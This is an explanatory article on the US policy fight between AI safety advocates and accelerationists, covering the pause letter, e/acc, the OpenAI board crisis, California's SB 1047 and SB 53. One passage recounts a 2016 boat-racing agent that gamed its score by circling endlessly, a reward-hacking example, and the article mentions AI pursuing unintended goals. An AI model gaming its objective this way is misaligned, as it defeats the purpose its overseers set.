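# Polarisation between AI safety advocates and accelerationists over procedural rules for frontier AI

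## Who are the safety advocates and the accelerationists?

The dispute between AI safety advocates and accelerationists concerns what the law should require of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In early 2023 that meant GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. Safety advocates think advanced AI could cause catastrophes, including human extinction, and want binding duties on its developers. Accelerationists think faster AI development is on balance good and regard most proposed rules as premature or harmful. The two sides have argued in public since 2023, mostly in the United States, first through open letters and manifestos and later over bills in California and in Congress.

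### The case for caution

The safety side's case reached a wide public that same month through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter's signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they were not seeking a ban on AI research in general or on products already in use.

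In its strongest form, the argument for a pause starts from the claim that developers are building systems that nobody, themselves included, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". Societies usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, as when investigators find the cause of an aircraft crash and regulators change the rules. That method fails for a harm from which nobody recovers, so precautions have to come before the accident. The signatories had such harms in mind when they asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". But no company can easily take these precautions alone, because the laboratories are in a race, and one that slows down while the others carry on falls behind without much reducing the danger. Mati, in *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments*, thought that a pause by a few laboratories acting alone would probably have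 done harm, but supported the letter out of a wish for humanity to get better at coordinating a pause in case it ever needs one. This need for coordination is why the letter demanded a pause that was public, verifiable and common to all the key actors, with the state as a backstop.

The signatories also put the burden of proof on the developer. They wanted powerful systems to go ahead only when there was good reason to be confident that the risks were manageable, with more confidence required for systems with larger possible effects. Laboratories were to spend the pause writing shared protocols that would make a system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories cited human cloning and germline modification as precedents for a halt. The letter contains no test for whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4", and no reason to think six months would be enough to write such strict protocols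 for systems that, by the signatories' own account, nobody understood.

Two months later, in May 2023, a more eminent group signed a much shorter statement. Its single sentence, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, but Meta's leaders did not. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion. The signatures made the worry harder to dismiss as fringe. But the statement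 committed its signatories to nothing, and they turned out to disagree on whether to stop building, build carefully or ask for a law.

### The case for speed

The word "accelerationist" in this dispute comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI start-up Extropic and whom the podcast Bankless later interviewed under both names. In a March 2023 Twitter conversation, transcribed on diyhpl.us as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that the founders bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar and that had taken up AI risk as a cause.

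In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to derive the movement's politics from physics. They argue that matter with a supply of energy tends to arrange itself so as to capture and dissipate more of it, and that this tendency produces life, intelligence and, on a larger scale, companies and markets. They see capitalism as itself a form of intelligence, which moves resources to the organisations that use them best. Their policy argument draws on a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher. As they state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. A population whose members are all alike cannot adapt, because selection has no differences to act on. On this view, a regulator who forbids some experiments reduces the variance and so slows adaptation, while relying on a crude model of a chaotic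 system that no one can fully observe. They also argue that top-down control is less robust, because corruption at the top of a hierarchy damages everything below it.

The argument about markets is old and respectable, but the argument from physics is weaker than intended. The universe's tendency towards some state gives nobody a reason to help it along. A reader made this objection beneath the text, using the example of a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the "will of the universe" is to recycle her nutrients. Fisher's theorem describes populations in which the less fit die out and the rest go on, so it gives no reassurance about an experiment that ends the whole population, which is what safety advocates fear.

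Jezos and bayeslord also say they have no particular allegiance to biological forms of intelligence, which some critics took as indifference to human extinction. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called that reading a smear, since Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The commenter thought the real disagreement was over whether markets will align AI with human interests by themselves.

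Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, brought these ideas to a much larger audience. In a June 2023 essay for a16z, he called developing AI "a moral obligation" and described public fear of it as a moral panic like those over electric lighting and the car. He restated the case that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which lists Jezos and bayeslord first among its "patron saints".

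Behind their rhetoric, accelerationists have a serious argument against delay. AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so whoever slows it down bears some responsibility for the people who die in the meantime. Andreessen calls such deaths "a form of murder". His historical example is nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should not be released until its makers can show it is safe, for stopping the spread of civilian reactors, and thinks the world has suffered for it since. Officials' incentives strengthen the argument. An official who fears blame will tend to refuse too much, because nobody can identify the patients whom a delayed treatment would have saved, as they can the victims of an accident.

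The rest of the case is about power. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Andreessen holds that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among the people closest to the buyer, so a central authority will plan badly however able its staff. He also counts regulatory capture and cartels among his enemies, and large firms could easily use a licensing office to shut out small ones. Authority granted for safety can also be extended to other purposes. Gordon (2023) reported in Fortune his warning that even moderating "egregiously terrible" content starts a slippery slope towards demands for more censorship. Whatever someone believes about the dangers of AI, even that it could cause extinction, they can share this last worry about the office that governments would create to prevent them.

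Axios, in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), judged that Andreessen would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped at the harm caused by delay. But he went on to list "bad ideas", including "existential risk", "risk management", "tech ethics" and "sustainability", and traced many of them to Communism. 404 Media, in *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, recognised in the manifesto the e/acc habit of dividing the world into good accelerationists and evil "decels" (decelerationists).

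The argument from irreversible harm and the argument from delay both depend on how much a delay would reduce the risk of human extinction, which neither Andreessen nor the letter's signatories estimate. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI would abolish death on the day it arrived, which is far too generous an assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Many safety advocates think a well-spent year could do that. Accelerationists think it would not, either because the risk is already negligible or because a year of government supervision would do nothing to reduce it. The two sides can therefore reach very different conclusions even if they value human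 life equally.

### The OpenAI board crisis

Until late 2023, this argument was confined to people who read manifestos. On 17 November, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. The company announced that Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, would take over in the interim (OpenAI, 2023). The directors said they dismissed Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with them (O'Brien, 2023).

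Three of OpenAI's six directors worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever appeared to have sided against the other two, according to Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Two of the three outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out. Fortune (2023) acknowledged that the cause of the firing was unclear, but said a leading early theory was a strain within OpenAI that overlapped with an industry split between "accelerationists" and "doomers".

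The board's position collapsed within days. On 19 November it appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. The next day Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that Altman and a group of OpenAI staff would join his company, according to an Economist article reprinted by Al Majalla. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* recounts that Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part and signed a letter calling on the board to resign. Altman then returned as chief executive.

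The episode is poor evidence of what either side believes. Altman and Sutskever had both signed the extinction statement six months earlier. The board did not mention safety in its public reason, and reports that December described complaints from senior employees about Altman's leadership. Commercial interests were also involved. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* describes the "doomers" as well-funded early leaders in the AI race with proprietary models, and their opponents as more often smaller firms trying to catch up.

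The crisis at OpenAI gave many people in Silicon Valley their first picture of the safety side, as a clique that had nearly destroyed the industry's leading company over a weekend. *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* is a fair example of this view. It treats "safetyists", "decels", "doomers" and effective altruists as one class of panic-prone people, though it concedes that the groups do not wholly overlap.

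### Divisions within each side

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, sorts safety advocates into two camps. Those in Camp A expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to arrive whatever they do, because of commercial competition, China or the absence of regulation. They conclude that their own company or country should build it first because it would be careful. Camp B wants nobody to race for it. Tegmark says Camp A leans towards voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B leans towards binding standards like those the US Food and Drug Administration applies to medicines, which can't be sold until independent experts approve them.

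Both camps could accept the 2023 sentence on extinction, so Tegmark uses the Statement on Superintelligence to tell them apart. The Future of Life Institute launched the statement in 2025, and more than 134,000 people have signed it. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for it. Tegmark reports that he invited the chief executive of every US frontier AI company to sign and that none did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, takes a harder line than the 2023 letter's signatories. He answered their call for a pause with a Time article entitled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". Mati also directed readers to this article.

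Tegmark was campaigning for Camp B when he made this distinction, and his scheme reflects that. It has no obvious place for people who work with or inside the AI companies but also want binding law, or for people who want substantial regulation but no prohibition.

Accelerationists differ over whether there is anything to fear from AI. Jezos and bayeslord dismiss the danger of a powerful but unconscious AI on the ground that evolution would favour conscious rivals. Andreessen promises to explain to worried people that their fears are unwarranted. Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, takes catastrophic risks seriously. But he doubts whether legislators can yet write good rules for a technology that changes this fast, and he worries about lock-in, the tendency of a rule to persist after it has stopped fitting. Safety advocates disagree with Jezos about whether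 the problem exists, but with Ball about the timing and design of rules, and evidence might settle parts of that disagreement.

### The AI ethics community

Researchers in AI ethics also want regulation, and many of them have little patience with the safety advocates. They study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the poor working conditions of the people who label training data. Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from them. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts their objection that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from present ones.

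Bristow and colleagues describe the grievances on each side, warning that their descriptions are stereotypes. Ethics researchers accuse safety researchers of assigning probabilities to catastrophes without evidence. They see safety researchers as a narrow group, mostly highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds, who claim to speak for humanity and take funding and official attention away from people whom algorithms are harming now. Safety researchers reply that their critics have never given sound arguments for dismissing uncontrollable AI and use insults instead. They add that if the danger is real, working only on present harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

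The two communities disagree partly because safety researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents beyond anyone's control, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. They also differ in values. Safety researchers give priority to protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics researchers to helping those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Yet both communities support many of the same policies and distrust the technology companies.

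In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and former OpenAI director Toner (2024) thought the quarrel was leaving industry lobbyists with less opposition. They noted that Andreessen's manifesto had listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy". They proposed measures that both communities could support for their own reasons, including independent audits of AI companies, a public incident-tracking system backed by government powers of investigation, compulsory disclosure of test results and risk management, and clear liability for harm.

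### Procedural and substantive rules

Audits, incident reports and disclosure are procedural constraints, which govern how a developer must act but don't limit what it may build. A substantive limit forbids or caps the building or release of a model, or requires permission for it. In road law, the requirement that truck drivers log their driving hours is procedural, while the speed limit is substantive.

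The pause letter's signatories asked for both a substantive limit, in the form of a six-month halt, and procedural measures, including auditing and the tracking of large computing facilities. A seemingly procedural duty, such as demonstrating safety before release, works as a ban if no developer can meet the standard of proof. This is why accelerationists distrust duties that look modest.

A law on frontier models also has to define which models it covers, in terms more precise than "more powerful than GPT-4". Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies, commonly 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Developers can estimate this amount before training starts, but they can learn what a model can do only by testing it. However, computation is a proxy for capability, and as training methods improve, a model below the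 threshold can match an older one above it.

Finally, the dispute is also about which government makes the rule. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, became part of it because California's legislature acted on frontier models before Congress did, with SB 1047 in 2024.

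## How did California's SB 1047 turn a policy disagreement into distrust?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Its sponsors were the youth group Encode Justice, the progressive non-profit Economic Security California Action, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 extinction statement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Before the veto, legislators rewrote most of the bill over at least ten versions, so a complaint that was fair in April could be false by September. During those months, many people on each side decided that the other was not arguing honestly.

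### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the form both houses finally passed, covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the threshold computation, so the bill applied to no model then on the market. The two tests for new models coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. Once computing became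 cheaper than that, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million and fall outside the law.

The bill required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model, publish it without trade secrets and other sensitive details, and then follow it. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, its safeguards and the conditions for shutting the model down. The aim was to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

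The bill required developers to assess, after training, whether a model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. If the risk was unreasonable, they could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation. This limit was substantive, but nearly everything else in the bill was procedural. Developers had to be able to shut down any training run and any copy of the model that they controlled. They had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. From 2026 they had to hire an independent auditor every year, and a senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The bill also protected employees who reported violations from retaliation, and it required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model.

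The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. For a model that had cost $100 million in computation, the civil penalty could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could seek an injunction without showing any such harm or threat. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would compare its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models, so the industry's own practices would have helped set the legal standard.

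### How the text changed

The version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) that Wiener introduced in February was much stricter. It had no cost test, and it also covered models that used less computation but would probably match the performance of a 10^26-operation model of 2024. Developers could not have begun training while there was an unreasonable risk that somebody, or the model itself, would use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. A new Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology would have received certifications, charged fees and issued guidance, which developers would have had to implement unless they qualified for an exemption.

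To be excused from SB 1047's full set of duties, a developer had to make a "positive safety determination" before training, certifying under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The California Legislature's April text renamed this a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. It also excused a developer who made an honest mistake, provided the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this still left developers in a "perpetual catch-22", because they could learn what a model was capable of only by training it. It argued that the bill therefore prevented them from training frontier models at all. Developers indeed cannot test a model before it exists, but a developer without the exemption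 could still train its model if it carried out the full set of duties.

In June the Assembly committee removed both the exemption and the ban on starting training. Some of its other amendments made the bill stricter. They let the Frontier Model Division, now under a five-member board, change the computation thresholds from 2027. They also made outside audits compulsory from 2028, after which no developer could release a covered model without a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Division. This requirement came close to a licence, although the committee assured critics that the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime".

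The August amendments, which LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates to the 19th and 22nd, made much larger concessions. They abolished the Frontier Model Division and left enforcement to the attorney general. They kept a board, enlarged to nine members, to approve regulations written by the existing Government Operations Agency. Legislators also removed the criminal penalty for perjury, restricted the attorney general's power to act before any harm had occurred, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Under the earlier standard, a protocol had to give good grounds for confidence that the developer would not produce a dangerous model. Reasonable care, a familiar idea from negligence law, requires only the precautions that a sensible developer would take. Under the final text, developers no longer needed an auditor's certificate before release, although annual audits would now begin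 in 2026.

Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, that Anthropic had suggested some of these changes to the bill and afterwards announced measured support. Kohler also reports that some advocates considered the result a watered-down compromise.

### The objections and the replies

Google, Meta and OpenAI, which the bill would have regulated, opposed it. They and the industry's trade associations predicted that regulating how companies develop models, rather than the harm people do with them, would hold back innovation. Andreessen Horowitz ran the loudest campaign, and Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, was another influential opponent. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports Wiener's answer that the bill was a "commonsense measure" that codified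 commitments the large companies had already made. But a company can change or break a voluntary commitment without penalty, so it could sincerely intend to keep its promises and still oppose the law.

The shutdown duty alarmed people who work with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would "shackle open-source development" because few people would build on a model that might stop working. The February text partly supported her concern, as it defined a full shutdown as covering every copy "within custody, control, or possession of a person" without making clear that this person was the developer. The June amendments excluded modified and unmodified copies outside the developer's control, and the final text referred throughout to models that the developer controlled, so developers would not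 have needed a way to shut down copies that other people had downloaded.

Open-weight developers had a better argument about responsibility for modified copies. Under the June text, a model's original developer stayed responsible for any copy that someone else fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 computing operations. The Assembly committee doubted whether a developer could guarantee the safety of such copies. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). According to leaked specifications, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee's remedy was to let the regulator revise the threshold later.

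A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw access, but one that has published the weights cannot. Reasonable care would therefore have required more of open developers before release, as opponents rightly said. Wiener pointed to the amendments he had made for open developers and denied that the burden was undue. Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill, argued instead that open models carry a real risk of irreversible harm, which a clause in the terms of service forbidding illegal use would not prevent. His reply is more convincing than the committee's assurance that the open-source community could "rest easy", because he accepted that the burden was unequal and gave a reason for it.

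The Chamber of Commerce also objected to making developers liable for other people's crimes, and thought liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. Under the final text, a developer was liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care and its model had caused or materially enabled the harm. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrated the sponsors' answer with a case in which Meta releases a model and al-Qaeda fine-tunes it for terrorism. He argued that a law placing the duty on the final user would then depend on al-Qaeda obeying California's regulations. In attacks of that kind, a safety rule can influence only the developer, but this doesn't show how much care a court should expect of it.

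Another disputed claim was that developers could go to prison. The bill never made it a crime to build or release a dangerous model, and its penalties were civil. Until August, however, it required developers to make certain certifications under penalty of perjury, so an executive who knowingly certified something false could have been prosecuted. The fear was understandable in February, when the certification was a prediction about a model that did not yet exist, although an honest error is not perjury. The final text contained no perjury clause, so by September the claim was wrong.

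The February version of the bill also gave more reason to distrust the proposed regulator than the final version in August did. In February, the Frontier Model Division could add requirements for safety protocols through its own guidance, and it would have financed itself from fees on the companies it oversaw. The final text required developers only to "consider" official guidance. The Government Operations Agency could change the computation thresholds each year, but it could adjust the $100 million test only for inflation, so only the legislature could have extended the law to a start-up with a cheap model.

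Other critics thought the harms themselves were too speculative. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, said the bill imposed "premature requirements" based on an underdeveloped science, and wanted legislators to deal with demonstrable problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener replied that other bills addressed many of those problems. Anthropic, citing its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts, thought serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. The Assembly committee considered it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. Both sides could accept the committee's judgement and still disagree, because the bill was about models that nobody had built yet. Lofgren wanted evidence of danger before imposing duties, while the sponsors expected that it would be too late by the time such evidence existed.

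OpenAI added that threats to national security were a matter for the federal government. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that preempted his own, and under the bill's final text, federal law prevailed wherever the two conflicted.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed an early version in May by 32 votes to 1. According to an encyclopaedia entry on the act, the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day. Alexander gives these votes as 49–15 and 29–9. Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill, as did Bengio, who called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation". Former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi joined Lofgren in opposing it.

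The two sides even disputed what the public thought of the bill. Alexander accuses the opponents of commissioning a poll with a loaded question. He reports that when people from both sides agreed on fair wording, Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25. His information came from the bill's supporters, and few respondents would have known its details.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with the sponsors that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and thought a California-only law might well be justified. His main objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether people would use a system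 in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

Supporters of the bill found Newsom's reasoning hard to take seriously. Alexander doubted that anyone held the opinion in Newsom's letter, since opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would leave small models alone and the sponsors had gladly given them. Zvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* against regulating uses instead. If the state lets companies develop dangerous systems and then restricts their use, he argued, it cannot enforce the restrictions on the users or on the systems.

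Newsom had nevertheless found a real gap in the bill. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the computation threshold, but a cheap and dangerous model would still have been exempt under the cost test. The February text had no cost test and counted performance as well as computation, so it would have covered at least some of the models that worried Newsom. The sponsors had accepted the cost test to reassure start-ups, and this concession to one group of opponents gave Newsom a reason for his veto, though he proposed no law of his own to cover the models he was worried about.

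On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of AI advisers that included Li. An article that Alexander quotes points out that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in a start-up she founded, a fact that the politicians who cited her against the bill had not mentioned. Alexander suspects that Newsom was repaying wealthy donors, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall campaign in 2021. That is possible, but Alexander offers no direct evidence that Conway's lobbying caused the veto.

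### Two histories of one campaign

Shortly before the veto, the writer Brian Chau gave the opponents' version in his newsletter, From the New World, quoting at length from his own article in Reason and one by Dean Ball in Pirate Wires. According to Ball, the release of ChatGPT persuaded policymakers that they had to act, and they took advice from the only groups that "showed up", most of which got their people and money from effective altruism. In Washington, other experts soon joined the conversation. The Senate's "Insight Forums" heard more than 150 AI leaders, including sceptics such as Andrew Ng of Stanford, and the rhetoric calmed down. That didn't happen in Sacramento, where Wiener had worked with effective altruists on housing for years. He turned to the Center for AI Safety, which had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder. Ball concludes that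 the Center and its director, Dan Hendrycks, "drafted the bill in all but name".

Alexander sympathises with the sponsors and relies on anonymous sources among them, yet he confirms much of this account. He recalls that an ex-girlfriend explained AI risk to a state senator, who took it seriously. He credits the three sponsors with much of the bill's content and support, and jokingly refers to "our conspiracy". He and Ball differ in how they see the people involved. Alexander describes Hendrycks as a tireless researcher who gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest. Ball presents him as the driving force behind a bill that most of the people it affected had no part in writing.

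In both accounts, a small network shaped the bill before the rest of the field was paying attention. Outside groups often help write bills in California, and neither account shows that the sponsors kept anyone out. Chau himself says that academics and companies had seen little reason to talk to legislators before SB 1047. Still, they were understandably alarmed to discover, months into the process, how far the bill had advanced on premises that one researcher in Chau's article likened to science fiction.

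Chau then claims, on weaker grounds, that once the sponsors met resistance, they began to present a bill for slowing down AI research as a bill about bioterrorism. As evidence of concealment, he quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, as saying that many people at other organisations agree with it but in public "say the watered-down version". The bill's history does not support his claim, because the first draft already listed biological weapons among the harms. But opponents had some basis for connecting the bill with a pause, since that draft did forbid some training runs and the Assembly committee quoted the 2023 pause letter at length in its case for regulation. A reader who accepted Chau's account had no reason to find the August amendments reassuring, since people who wanted to stop AI might well soften a bill to pass it.

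The sponsors also came away aggrieved. They had given up the new regulator, the perjury clause and the stricter standard of care, and had gained Anthropic's support but not that of Google, Meta or OpenAI. Alexander calls Andreessen Horowitz's campaign dishonest. He was especially irritated that opponents kept calling the bill a plot by the big AI companies to shut out competitors after three of the biggest had opposed it. The companies' opposition is good evidence against that charge, but it does not address Ball's complaint, which was about philanthropists. Chau wrote of a wave of lawmakers changing their minds, but votes against the bill in the California Senate had risen only from one to nine.

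After the veto, some supporters warned that the industry had turned down the best offer it would ever get, and that anti-technology socialists would write the next bill. Rob Wiblin, a host of the effective altruist podcast 80,000 Hours, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" with unions, actors and AI ethicists. Alexander was tempted, because socialist magazines had covered the bill more fairly than he expected and he thought the fight had shown the left that "doomers" were willing to oppose at least some Silicon Valley billionaires.

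The idea dismayed Ball. His Pirate Wires article had treated effective altruists' influence on Wiener as "toxic", but in the response to the veto that Alexander quotes, he called the safety movement a long-term friend of technological progress. He feared that an alliance with people who simply disliked AI would turn it into the "anti-AI" movement its critics described. He proposed that the two camps split up SB 1047 and work on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency one at a time. California enacted rules on transparency and whistleblowers the following year, in SB 53.

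## Why does each side doubt the other's good faith?

Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. Dean Ball had proposed something close to this after the veto of SB 1047, and he supported SB 53. But by mid-October, a White House official had accused Anthropic of frightening people to win regulation that suited it, and a campaigner for SB 53 had accused OpenAI of using the courts to intimidate him. Both accusations rest on real events, but those events are weaker evidence of motive than the accusers think.

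### Anthropic and regulatory capture

The accusation against Anthropic was a response to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech by its co-founder Jack Clark (2025). Clark compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But people who look closely at today's AI systems, he argued, find "a real and mysterious creature" that its makers do not fully understand. He urged the public to force companies to publish what they know about AI's effects on jobs and mental health, and about systems that pursue goals their developers never intended.

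David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, answered on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing". Clark said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and hoped they would prevent the kind of restrictive, reactive regulation that he thought had been imposed on nuclear power. Andreessen also uses the example of nuclear power,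 but to argue against precaution.

Sacks claimed that Anthropic's fear was a tactic and that the resulting rules would benefit the company. Clark offers good evidence against the first claim when he recalls a blog post that he and Dario Amodei published in December 2016, while both worked at OpenAI. They had trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly, crashing and catching fire, because it scored more points that way than by finishing the race. They saw this as an illustration of the safety problem years before they founded Anthropic or had a product to protect. A suspicious reader could still find support for Sacks's claim in Clark's speech, which predicted "some crisis" and remarked that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". Clark was also no more charitable to his opponents than Sacks was to him, saying that people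 were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI was only a tool.

The claim that regulation benefits large AI companies is easier to test. Regulation can favour large firms because some compliance costs are fixed. If a safety report costs every firm the same amount, it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue, and an incumbent may accept the cost because it burdens rivals more. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so it had to bear costs that exempt start-ups did not. If the law protected incumbents, others should also have welcomed it, yet no other major AI company publicly supported the bill.

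Capture could work in subtler ways. A company that has just reached $500 million in revenue must meet the same fixed costs as Anthropic with a fourteenth of the revenue. A start-up that builds on another company's open-weight model could suffer if the law discouraged that company from releasing it. Anthropic also had less to change than a developer starting from nothing, because it first published a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic (2026) says such voluntary frameworks helped to inform SB 53, among other laws. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, so the head start was probably small. SB 53 looks like a poor way to shut out start-ups, whatever Anthropic hoped to gain from it.

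The argument resumed in August 2026 on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker, citing people he trusted, claimed Amodei had said that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Baker named no witness. Amodei wrote that his company tried hard to make proposals that slowed frontier developers and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI" (DMVs are the state offices that issue driving licences), with models waiting for approval while China went ahead.

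Sacks's objection is a better argument than the one about fear-mongering because, like Andreessen's earlier warning about licensing offices, it does not depend on anyone's motives. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, though he concedes that big chains probably find compliance easier. But Sacks's objection applies to licensing, and SB 53 does not require developers to get permission to release a model.

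### Shared funders and the Biden order

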